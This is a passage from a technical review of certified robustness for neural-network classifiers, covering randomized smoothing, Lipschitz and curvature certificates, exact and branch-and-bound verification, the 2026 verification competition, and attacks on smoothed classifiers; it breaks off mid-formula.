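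The two limits can also be combined. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the slope of the smoothed score is at most

$$L\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}\,L\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. This is below both $L$ and $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, the steepest slope that noise alone allows. It helps most when those two limits are equal. The slope limit is then 21% lower than either and the radius about 26% larger. In the example, the radius rises from 1.5 to 1.52.

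That formula uses the steepest slope possible at any score. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, find the steepest slope for a given smoothed score $p$. Without a Lipschitz constant, the worst base score is a sudden step from 0 to 1. With one, it is a ramp of width $1/L$. For σ = 1, the slope is at most

$$L\left[\Phi\!\left(s_0 + \tfrac{1}{L}\right) - \Phi(s_0)\right],$$

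where $s_0$ is the start of the ramp, placed so that the average score equals $p$. At $p$ = 0.8 and $L$ = 0.2 the limit is 0.16, compared with 0.28 from the noise alone and 0.2 from $L$ alone. Following the worst ramp down to 1/2 gives a radius of 1.60. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of $L$, with the same smoothed score and σ = 1.

| $L$ | Radius from $L$ alone | Radius from noise alone | Radius from both |
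|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 0.84 | 1.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The gain depends on the product $L\sigma$ and nearly disappears once the product is well above 1. For an ordinary ResNet-110 trained with noise of σ = 0.5, the 2025 paper estimates a local Lipschitz constant of 19. Even if that estimate were a proven upper bound, the radius would grow by less than 0.1%. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a proven upper bound of about 10 billion. LiResNet, a network built to have a small constant, has an estimated constant of 4.8 and a proven upper bound of 6.

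### What the Lipschitz experiments show

The 2023 paper tests its slope bound on a CIFAR-10 network that is 5-Lipschitz by construction. The noise is set to limit the slope to 5 as well, and combining the two limits helps most when they are equal. The table gives certified accuracy at four radii.

| Limit used | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network only, no noise | 40.0% | 33.6% | 27.2% | 9.2% |
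| Noise only | 47.9% | 32.0% | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| Both | 52.6% | 46.2% | 39.1% | 13.5% |

All three rows divide the gap between the top two scores by a maximum slope. None of them uses Cohen and colleagues' radius, so the table doesn't show that the combined bound beats the standard certificate.

Some of the gains are also larger than the theory allows. If the combined bound makes every radius 26% larger, an image that it certifies at 0.25 must have a radius of at least 0.197 from the noise alone. Only 32.0% of images reach even 0.19 in the noise-only row, but the combined row certifies 39.1% at 0.25. Something other than the slope bound probably differs between the two rows.

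The 2025 paper applies its ramp bound to LiResNet with σ = 0.12, and the resulting curve comes much closer to the accuracy measured under attack. Delattre and colleagues say that these results are not certificates. They estimate the Lipschitz constant by searching for steep places, which can miss the steepest one, and they evaluate the slope limit only at the input, not along the attacker's whole path. With the proven limit of 6 and a smoothed score of 0.8, the ramp would enlarge the radius by about 8%, from 0.101 to 0.109.

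### Gains from better confidence intervals

Both papers also report improvements that don't depend on a Lipschitz constant at all. They come from losing less to sampling error.

Turning scores into votes can add a lot of variance. If a score hovers around 1/2, it barely varies, but the votes flip between 0 and 1. The 2023 paper therefore averages scores and uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, whose margin of error shrinks with the measured variance $S$:

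$$\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}.$$

With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the margin is 0.021 for a variance of 0.25 and 0.006 for a variance of 0.01. For each image, the procedure tests votes and two smoother ways of converting the network's outputs into scores, at 50 settings of sharpness. It selects the combination with the largest radius on a preliminary sample, then certifies with fresh copies.

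Delattre and colleagues applied this to an existing model that removes noise from an image before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.2% at radius 0.5 and from 29.9% to 32.4% at radius 1. On ImageNet it rose from 51.6% to 53.9% at radius 1. The gains were larger at high noise levels, where the votes are more divided. With σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 33.1% to 43.2%.

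When the procedure chooses the conversion separately for each image, the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier chosen at the original input. If an attacker changes the input, the procedure may choose a different conversion, and the certificate doesn't cover the resulting classifier. Fixing one conversion in advance would avoid this problem but would probably lose some of the gain.

The 2025 paper improves the certificate that uses the runner-up's probability. On ImageNet, bounding every label separately means dividing the 0.1% error rate among 1,000 labels. Delattre and colleagues instead use 100 preliminary copies to sort the labels into a few groups. The most likely labels each get their own group, and all the unlikely labels share one. No label can be more probable than its group, so it is enough to bound each group, which usually takes three to five bounds. With 10,000 copies,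 the largest certifiable radius is 2.99σ if the error rate is divided among 1,000 labels and 3.15σ if it is divided among four groups. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method roughly matched whichever older interval was better at each noise level, and sometimes beat both. The certificate is valid for any base classifier.

### Decision trees

For a decision tree, the worst case can be computed exactly. Lee and colleagues do this for trees that test each feature at most once, with attacks measured by the number of features changed. Suppose the features are yes-or-no answers and the noise keeps each one with probability $a$ and flips it with probability $b = 1-a$. Let $V(i, r)$ be the lowest probability of the winning label below node $i$ when the attacker can change $r$ features there. If the original input goes to child $L$ and the other child is $M$, then $V(i,r)$ is the smaller of

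$$\min_{u+v=r}\; a\,V(L,u) + b\,V(M,v) \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{u+v=r-1}\; b\,V(L,u) + a\,V(M,v).$$

In the first expression, the attacker leaves the feature at node $i$ unchanged, and in the second, the attacker uses one change on it. The two branches test different features, so the attacker's budget is split between them. Dynamic programming solves the leaves first and works up to the root.

For example, take a tree with five features and $a$ = 0.75. Feature 1 selects a branch. In one branch the prediction changes only if features 2 and 4 both differ from the original input, and in the other only if features 3 and 5 both do. The class probability is 0.9375. A certificate based on this probability alone has a worst case of 0.44 after two changes, so it covers only one change. The tree calculation gives a worst case of 0.56 after two changes and 0.53 after three, so it certifies three.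 Four changes can lower the probability to 0.44, so no certificate can cover more than three. The tree calculation needs no sampling.

The restriction on repeated features is severe, because large trees usually test important features many times. If two branches test the same feature, one change to that feature affects both, so we can no longer divide the perturbation budget between them.

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) also uses dynamic programming, but to compute the exact distribution of a model's output under noise. The model averages hundreds of decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. The method groups the stumps by feature and, because the noise is independent across features, can add one group at a time. To keep the number of possible totals manageable, it rounds each stump's output to a grid of typically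 100 values when building the model.

This gives $p_A$ exactly, and Horváth and colleagues put it into the ordinary radius formula. Doing so removes the sampling error and the ceiling of 3.81σ, but the certificate still assumes the worst region for that $p_A$, even though a sum of stumps can't produce every region. The whole calculation took about 1.2 seconds for a task with about 2,000 images of handwritten digits and more than 500 stumps. They report up to four times the certified accuracy of earlier methods for tree-based models. The drawback is a simpler model, since a sum of stumps can't represent interactions between features.

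### Low-rank projections and symmetries

Also in 2020, Awasthi and colleagues studied classifiers that first project the input onto a subspace with far fewer dimensions. Changes perpendicular to the subspace don't affect such a classifier's output, so its decision regions extend unchanged in those directions. The projection also removes most of the noise. If it keeps 300 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions, the typical length of the noise that reaches the network falls from 55σ to 17σ, which can raise $p_A$.

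For a given $p_A$, the ℓ2 radius stays the same, because the classifier could still be a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to a direction inside the subspace. The certificate improves in directions the projection suppresses, and the improvement can be large for ℓ∞ attacks. Let $N$ be the largest ℓ2 length that a change of at most 1 per pixel value can have after projection. An ℓ2 radius $R$ then certifies an ℓ∞ radius of $R/N$. For a projection onto $k$ dimensions, $N$ lies between $\sqrt{k}$ and $\sqrt{d}$. With $R$ = 0.84 and $k$ = 300, the ℓ∞ radius is between 4 and 12 brightness steps.

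A low rank doesn't guarantee the better figure. If the subspace includes uniform changes in brightness, an attacker can brighten every pixel equally and the projection removes none of the change, so $N$ is $\sqrt{d}$. Computing $N$ exactly is hard, but Awasthi and colleagues developed a fast algorithm for upper bounds on it. The projection also discards detail outside the subspace, which may lower the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

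Some models are built so that certain transformations never change their predictions. A classifier for three-dimensional point clouds, for example, may give the same prediction when the whole object is moved. Schuchardt and Günnemann use such invariances in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*. Their simpler certificate covers every input that the model's symmetries can move into the ordinary certified ball.

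Suppose a cloud has 1,000 points and the ordinary radius is 0.84. An attacker who moves half of the points by 0.05 in the same direction makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.12, which exceeds the radius. Moving the whole cloud back by 0.025 leaves a change of 0.79, so the certificate covers the attack. The radius is still 0.84, because an attacker can choose a change that doesn't move the cloud's center.

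Schuchardt and Günnemann also derive tight certificates by searching for the worst case only among classifiers with the symmetry. For translation, this can't enlarge the certified ball, because some half-spaces are unaffected by moving the whole point cloud. But no half-space with its boundary away from the origin is unchanged by every rotation, so requiring rotational symmetry excludes the usual worst case. They found that the tight certificates can be much stronger, but that the simpler ones are a good approximation in practical cases. Both kinds require exact symmetry, so they don't apply to a network that has only learned from rotated examples to give similar answers.

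### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models are trained to remove noise from images, and many can take a label as a hint. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image, reconstructs it once with each label as the hint, and returns the label with the smallest average error across many noise levels. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows that this averaging already gives the classifier a Lipschitz constant, provided the network's reconstructed pixel values stay between 0 and 1, which clipping ensures.

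The resulting certificate is weak, with a radius that can't exceed 0.39 and averages 0.156 on CIFAR-10. The proof implies a Lipschitz constant of about 1.3, but a search for large gradients found none above 0.02. The true radius may therefore be much larger, though a search can't prove it.

For their main results, Chen and colleagues adapt the classifier to accept noisy images and then apply ordinary randomized smoothing. The next table compares its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of DensePure, an earlier method that uses a diffusion model to clean the image and a separate network to classify it.

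| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

The diffusion classifier used a tenth as many noisy copies and no extra training data, whereas DensePure used a larger set of images. But the certificates in both rows come from $p_A$ alone. Knowing how to remove noise raises $p_A$ by making the base classifier more accurate on noisy copies, but it doesn't narrow the set of candidate classifiers, so the underestimation gap remains.

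Chen and colleagues point out that a Lipschitz base model should allow a larger certificate, but they consider an exact formula infeasible. The error-function formula in the 2023 paper is already exact for the maximum slope. Chen and colleagues didn't apply any such bound in their experiments.

Each noisy copy requires a reconstruction for every label at many noise levels. With 10,000 copies, 10 labels and 1,000 levels, certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes about 100 million network runs. Chen and colleagues report a billion, but their formula gives a tenth of that. For ImageNet, they reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels, used only 1,000 copies and quickly discarded unlikely labels. Certified accuracy at radius 1 was 32.8%, compared with 18.6% for DensePure.

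## Measuring the distance to the boundary without noise

Some methods certify the base classifier instead of the smoothed one by using the network's weights to bound the distance from an input to the decision boundary. In their standard form, they draw no samples, so their guarantees have no failure probability and the same input always gets the same radius.

Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. The boundary of the ball-shaped region in 3,072 dimensions is 56 from the input, but the smoothed radius at σ = 1 is only 8.15. The smoothed radius can also be larger than the base classifier's. A tiny region with a different label 0.01 from the input limits the base classifier's radius to 0.01 but barely affects the vote over noisy copies.

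### Margin, slope and curvature

The margin $m$ is the winning label's score minus a rival's score, and the boundary between the two labels is where $m = 0$. If $m$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $m/L$ is a certified radius. For example, a margin of 1 and a constant of 2 give a radius of 0.5. With several rivals, the certified radius is the smallest $m/L$ among them.

When $L$ applies to the whole list of scores instead of one difference, Brau and colleagues divide the score difference by $L\sqrt2$. The $\sqrt2$ is needed because a change of length 1 in the list can raise one score by about 0.71 and lower another by the same amount, which changes their difference by about 1.41.

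A large margin guarantees a large distance to the boundary only if the network's Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues measured the margin of a standard network, ResNet-56, along a path from a CIFAR-10 image towards the boundary. The margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of about 146. For the same image, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 certified a radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

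The constant $L$ must bound the margin's slope everywhere, even though the margin may fall much more slowly near the input. Backpropagation gives the exact slope at the input, but that slope alone can't certify a radius, because the margin could become steeper a short distance away. A certificate also needs a curvature limit $K$, a Lipschitz constant for the gradient. Moving the input by a distance $t$ then changes the gradient by at most $Kt$.

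Let $g$ be the length of the margin's gradient at the input. After a distance $t$, the slope is at most $g + Kt$. Adding up these slopes from 0 to $r$ shows that the margin has fallen by at most $gr + Kr^2/2$. The boundary can't be closer than the distance at which this equals $m$:

$$\frac{K}{2}r^2 + gr - m = 0, \qquad r = \frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2Km}}{K}.$$

With $m$ = 1, $g$ = 0.5 and $K$ = 1, the square root is 1.5 and the radius is 1.0, twice the 0.5 obtained from a Lipschitz constant of 2. The Lipschitz radius is smaller because it is computed with a slope of 2 along the whole path, while the slope along the worst path rises only from 0.5 to 1.5.

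*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) introduced certificates of this kind but computed them with a numerical search. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) gives the closed formula and shows when it beats the Lipschitz certificate. In the example, it does so only when $K$ is below 6. One can also combine the two limits by letting the slope rise at rate $K$ until it reaches $L$ and then holding it there. The next table shows the result for the same margin, slope and Lipschitz constant.

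| Curvature limit $K$ | Radius from $L$ alone | Radius from slope and curvature | Radius from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

### Curvature limits for trained networks

Gaussian smoothing limits the curvature of any smoothed classifier. Without noise, the limit has to come from the network itself. A ReLU network has no finite curvature bound $K$, because its slope jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off. Curvature certificates therefore need smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

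For a network with one hidden layer, only the second derivatives of the activation functions vary with the input. Singla and Feizi replace these derivatives with their largest and smallest possible values, which gives a fairly tight bound. For deeper networks, they multiply the norms of the layers' weight matrices, which also multiplies the looseness of each layer's bound.

The search for the closest boundary point minimizes half the squared distance from the input plus a multiplier $\eta$ times the margin. The margin is zero on the boundary, so for any $\eta$ the minimum is a lower bound on half the squared distance to the boundary. The margin may curve downwards, but its curvature is at most $K$ in size. For $\eta$ between 0 and $1/K$, the distance term therefore curves upwards at least as much as the margin term curves downwards, and the search can't get stuck at a local minimum. If the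 point it finds lies on the boundary, no boundary point is closer and the certified radius is exact.

Singla and Feizi tested sigmoid networks on MNIST. The next table compares the average radius their method certified with that of CROWN, a method that passes linear bounds through the layers. The last two columns show results for networks trained with a penalty on the curvature limit.

| Layers | CROWN, standard training | Curvature, standard training | CROWN, with penalty | Curvature, with penalty |
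|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.41 | 1.05 |

With standard training, the curvature certificate is almost useless for four-layer networks. Training with the penalty makes it the better method at every depth and lowers accuracy on unaltered digits by at most one percentage point. With stronger penalties, the search found a provably closest boundary point for 44% of the digits with two layers, 23% with three and 20% with four. Without the penalty, it found one for at most 2%.

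These figures overstate the protection somewhat, because Singla and Feizi normally checked only the boundary with the runner-up label. The boundary with a lower-scoring label can be closer if the margin over that label falls faster. Entesari and colleagues' formula takes the minimum over all rival labels. Singla and Feizi also averaged the radii over only 150 correctly classified images per network.

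Entesari and colleagues extended the curvature limit to convolutional and residual networks and tested it on CIFAR-10. For a network of 1-Lipschitz layers, adding a curvature penalty raised certified accuracy from 35.0% to 39.3% at radius 0.28, and from 26.5% to 31.6% at radius 0.42. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 57.2% to 53.2%. The results being compared differ in both training and certificate, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the formula.

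The same limit can also prove that an attack exists. If the attacker moves straight against the gradient, the slope is at least $g - Kt$, so the margin must reach zero by the distance

$$\frac{g - \sqrt{g^2 - 2Km}}{K},$$

provided $g^2 \ge 2Km$. With $m$ = 0.1, $g$ = 0.5 and $K$ = 1, the boundary is therefore between 0.17 and 0.28 from the input. On one CIFAR-10 network with 56.19% accuracy, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16% of images at radius 0.14 and proved that attacks exist for another 6.45%. The true robust accuracy at that radius is therefore between 47.16% and 49.74%. An ordinary gradient-based attack lowered the upper figure to 48.46%, so in this case the certificate misses at most 1.3% of the images.

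### Crossing the polytopes of a ReLU network

ReLU networks have no curvature limit, but they are piecewise linear. Each hidden neuron is either on or off for a given input, and the network is a linear function across all inputs with the same pattern of on and off neurons. These inputs fill a polytope, a region with flat sides, and crossing a side normally switches exactly one neuron. Inside each polytope, the boundary between two labels is also flat.

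Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, use this structure to compute the exact distance to the boundary. Their algorithm, GeoCert, grows a ball around the input:

1. Find the polytope that contains the input, and list its sides in order of distance.
2. Take the nearest side on the list. If it is part of the decision boundary, stop, because its distance is the exact radius.
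3. Otherwise, cross it into the next polytope, add that polytope's sides to the list, and repeat step 2.

Suppose a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons has the margin

$$3 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 2),$$

and the input is (0, 0). Both neurons are off there, and the nearest side is $x_1 = 1$. Beyond it the margin falls to zero at $x_1$ = 2.5, so the list now contains a piece of the decision boundary at distance 2.5. GeoCert can't stop yet, because the side $x_2 = 2$ is closer. Beyond that side the boundary is at distance 2.3. The fourth polytope, where both neurons are on, begins at distance 2.24, and its piece of boundary is 2.51 away. The next item on the list is the boundary at 2.3, which is the exact answer. A Lipschitz certificate would give only 0.29, because the margin's slope is 10.2 in the fourth polytope.

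Jordan and colleagues also use a Lipschitz constant to speed up the search. At any point, the margin divided by the constant is a lower bound on the remaining distance to the boundary. GeoCert adds this bound to the distance already covered so that it first searches places where the boundary might be close. With this bound, GeoCert also starts from the ordinary Lipschitz certificate and improves on it, so stopping early still gives a valid radius.

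GeoCert was tested on 128 MNIST images, using small networks that distinguish ones from sevens. For a network with 70 hidden neurons, the average exact distance to the boundary was 1.56, compared with 1.29 from a fast Lipschitz method. GeoCert took 4.8 seconds per image. In a comparison on a few digits, its adversarial examples were on average 32% closer to the original images than those found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method for finding small changes that cause misclassification.

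### Why exact computation scales badly

A network with $n$ hidden neurons has up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, which is about $10^{21}$ for 70 neurons. Many patterns match no input, and GeoCert visits only the polytopes that its ball reaches, but the number it visits can still grow exponentially. Each polytope can have up to $n$ sides, and finding the distance to a side may require solving an optimization problem.

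The difficulty depends on more than the number of neurons. GeoCert took 22 seconds per image on Jordan and colleagues' network with 40 hidden neurons, longer than on the one with 70. This is probably because the smaller network's first hidden layer has 20 neurons instead of 10, so the polytopes have 20 dimensions instead of 10. Mixed-integer programming, an older exact method that gives each neuron a yes-or-no variable, was faster than GeoCert on both networks. On a third network, with three layers of 20 neurons, neither method finished within five minutes.

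Current verifiers usually check whether the label can change within a given distance, which is easier than measuring the distance to the boundary. They also avoid visiting polytopes one at a time. A verifier first computes the range of inputs that each neuron can receive, then replaces the bent graph of each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with straight lines above and below it. This gives a quick lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is negative, the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into two cases, with one neuron on or off, and bounds each case separately.

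In the example with two neurons, changes of size up to 2.2 let the first neuron's input, $x_1 - 1$, range from −3.2 to 1.2, and the second's, $x_2 - 2$, from −4.2 to 0.2. Replacing both ReLUs with straight lines gives a lower bound of −0.76 on the margin, which is negative and so doesn't rule out a change of label. The verifier therefore splits on the first neuron. If it is off, the margin is at least 3 − 10 × 0.2 = 1. If it is on, $x_1$ is at least 1, so $x_2$ is at most 1.96. The second neuron is then off, and the margin is at least 3 − 2 × 1.2 = 0.6. The margin is positive in both cases, so no change of size up to 2.2 can alter the label.

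Each further split can double the number of cases, so the worst-case running time is still exponential. Verifiers speed up the search by bounding thousands of cases in parallel on a GPU and by choosing which neurons to split.

### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest public comparison of verifiers, held in July 2026. Each tool receives a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit. It earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

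α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, placed first among 13 tools. The verifier vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third.

The image benchmarks show what scale the field is attempting.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Task | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
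| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 questions | 100 seconds each |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 200 questions | 100 seconds each |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 questions, each pixel value changes by at most 1 step in 255 | 100 seconds each |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 questions, from one changed pixel to all of them | 20 minutes on average |

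A network can be on this list even if no tool can verify it against every useful attack. VGG16 has by far the most parameters, but some of its questions allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons in a fixed state. The transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers also removed the questions that a simple method could answer, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample of images would be.

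Some tools in the competition can report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox, which finished twelfth, searches for violations and may report that a property holds when it finds none. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. Two other entrants, NNV and n2v, include a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The leading tools mainly rely on bounds that cover every input in the region.

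### A tangent plane that certifies one class

A designer can avoid the search by choosing a network whose geometry makes the distance easy to bound. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, do this for two-class problems in which attackers want to cause only one kind of misclassification. A spammer, for example, wants a filter to accept spam but has no reason to get ordinary mail blocked.

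Their network computes a convex function $f$, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards. The classifier returns the sensitive class, such as spam, when $f$ is positive. A convex function lies on or above every one of its tangent planes, so moving the input by $\delta$ leaves a score of at least

$$f(x) - \|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|\delta\|.$$

The sensitive class is therefore safe for every change shorter than $f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$. This radius is the curvature formula's limit as $K$ approaches zero, because only downward curvature can bring the boundary closer, and a convex function has none. With a margin of 1 and a slope of 0.5, the radius is 2.

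In one dimension, let $f(x) = x^2 - 1$. At $x = 2$ the score is 3 and the slope is 4, so the certificate is 0.75, and the true distance to the boundary is 1. At $x = 0$ the classifier returns the other class and the slope is zero, so the tangent line never reaches zero, even though the boundary is 1 away. The method can't certify this class because the graph may rise above its tangent line at any rate.

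To make a ReLU network convex, it is enough to forbid negative weights between hidden layers and on the output layer. The price is that the other class must then occupy a convex region. Pfrommer and colleagues relax this restriction by first applying a simple feature map $\varphi$, which for CIFAR-10 adds the absolute difference between each pixel value and the dataset's average. The radius becomes

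$$r = \frac{f(\varphi(x))}{\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\,\|\nabla f(\varphi(x))\|},$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)$ is the feature map's Lipschitz constant, at most $\sqrt2$ here for ℓ2 attacks.

Certifying an image takes one forward and one backward pass. For CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, this took 0.0018 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for randomized smoothing and 9.1 seconds for a single α,β-CROWN query, which ran on a smaller network. The radii were at least as good as those of the other methods for ℓ1 attacks and comparable for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

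The largest gain was on malware files, where the radii were about 100 times those from smoothing. Each input feature is one byte, and an ℓ1 radius of $r$ covers arbitrary changes to $r$ bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues don't expect this result to have an immediate practical impact, because reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes without changing what the program does.

The convex shape is less restrictive in high dimensions than it sounds. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to reconstruct each cat image in the training set as a weighted average of the dog images, and each dog image from the cat images, and failed every time. So some convex network without a feature map classifies all of those training images correctly. The one they trained reached only 73.4% accuracy, so the present obstacle is finding the right weights. Even perfect training accuracy wouldn't guarantee good results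 on new images.

### Scores that measure distance

The Lipschitz certificate is exact when the margin falls at its maximum rate all the way to the boundary. For a two-class network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, this happens if the score equals the signed distance to the boundary (positive on one side, negative on the other).

For the slab, the signed distance is $1.28 - |s|$, where $s$ is the position across the slab measured from its centre. At the centre, the score and the certified radius are both 1.28. Halving the score everywhere would keep every label and the Lipschitz limit of 1 but reduce the certified radius there to 0.64. To avoid this loss, training must keep the gradient's length equal to 1, not merely at most 1. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed to have this property. If the score is smooth and its gradient has length 1 throughout a region around the boundary,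 the score equals the signed distance near the boundary.

Every two-class classifier has a signed distance function, which always has a Lipschitz constant of 1. This function gives the same labels as the classifier and the exact radius for each input, so in principle limiting the constant to 1 does not reduce accuracy. The radii may still be tiny if the classifier's boundary is close to the data. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz score on a bounded set. Whether this also holds for networks with many outputs is an open question.

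A network is 1-Lipschitz if every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, because the network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Orthogonal matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, so their constant is 1. Some designs add a training penalty for departing from orthogonality, but this doesn't guarantee that the constant stays within the limit. Others compute the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives a matrix within the limit, or use a training step that moves only between orthogonal matrices.

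The margins must also be large, so the training loss usually targets a margin of at least $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$ for a target radius $\epsilon$. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set increases certified accuracy by about 5%, and that images generated by diffusion models have raised it by up to 8%. They don't expect these gains to continue indefinitely, because each further gain of the same size requires twice as much data as the last.

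The standard attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, because they multiply the input by weights that also depend on the input. Modified versions have one, but as of this October 2026 review, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounding

Numerical errors can make a certificate wrong even when it doesn't rely on sampling. Most of the proofs treat weights and scores as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Many programs also estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early gives a constant that is too small, which makes the certified radius too large. Gram iteration, a newer method, avoids this error by approaching the true value from above.

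Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues audited the published code for GloRo, a well-known method for training Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58. If these certificates were correct, at most 1.58% of the images could have adversarial examples within that radius, but Tobler and colleagues found them for a larger share.

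Rounding also affects attacks that land almost exactly on the boundary. Under the 2026 competition's rules, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If the network's output then misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since rounding also affects the network they run to check the output.

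## Comparing the two kinds of certificate fairly

Papers on geometric certificates usually report larger radii than a probability-only baseline gives. The increase may come from better knowledge of the decision region, but it may also come from different smoothing noise, a better-trained network or extra model runs.

### Three ways to measure the gain

For invented decision regions like the half-space, the slab and the ball, we can calculate the perfect certificate and therefore the exact underestimation gap. Tests on these regions show whether a method can eliminate the gap in principle, but not whether trained networks have such regions.

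For a trained network, an attack on the smoothed classifier gives an upper limit on an image's true radius, though a weak attack gives a loose limit. If an image has a certified radius of 0.8 and an attack succeeds at distance 1.2, geometric information could add at most 0.4 to the certified radius.

Comparing certified accuracy at an equal total number of model runs shows what a user would gain. Both certificates must apply to the same smoothed classifier and images, with the same total error rate. Any runs used to choose the information noise count towards the total. This comparison accounts for the runs needed to learn about the region, but it can't show how much of the gap remains.

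### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For images with a certified radius of $R$, they searched for adversarial examples within 1.5$R$ and 2$R$, and found some in both searches. For images where the search within 1.5$R$ succeeded, even a perfect certificate would be at most 50% larger than $R$.

Salman and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers by following a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input, and plotted accuracy under attack next to certified accuracy. A better certificate could add at most the gap between the two curves. Their networks, trained on such attacks, had higher certified accuracy than Cohen and colleagues' networks had under attack. Even a perfect certificate for the older networks would therefore have given lower certified accuracy than the ordinary formula gave for the newer ones.

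Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, found a much larger gap. They attacked 200 ImageNet photographs with three methods that use only the predicted label, allowing up to 2,000 queries. On average, the distance from a photograph to its adversarial example was at least 30 times the certified radius.

A better certificate probably couldn't close most of that 30-fold gap. The smoothing noise was weak, with σ between 0.05 and 0.25. At σ = 0.05, 100,000 noisy copies can't certify a radius above 0.19, even if the classifier gives them all the same label. Label-only attacks also often miss the closest adversarial examples. One of the three attacks needed larger changes to fool an ordinary, unsmoothed ResNet-50 than to fool a smoothed network trained on noise.

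Random predictions weaken these attacks further. Maho and colleagues measured *more* robustness when the classifier used fewer noisy copies per prediction, because unstable answers near the boundary disrupt the binary search that the attacks use to find it. The ideal smoothed classifier's true radius does not depend on the number of copies, so the extra measured robustness comes from the attack failing. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) avoids this problem by reusing the same noise vectors for every prediction. Under a gradient attack, the fixed and random versions became equally robust at around 5 copies, which suggests that the protection comes from averaging over nearby inputs rather than from unpredictability.

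An attack on the base classifier doesn't give a valid limit for the smoothed one. In one example from Maho and colleagues, the smoothed classifier's answer changed only about 4.0 beyond the point where the base classifier's did. They explain such differences with an approximation from reliability engineering. Suppose the base classifier's boundary is $\beta\sigma$ from the input and has curvatures $\kappa_i$, in units of $1/\sigma$, along its $d-1$ directions. The share of noisy copies beyond it is then about

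$$\Phi(-\beta)\prod_{i=1}^{d-1}\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta\kappa_i}},$$

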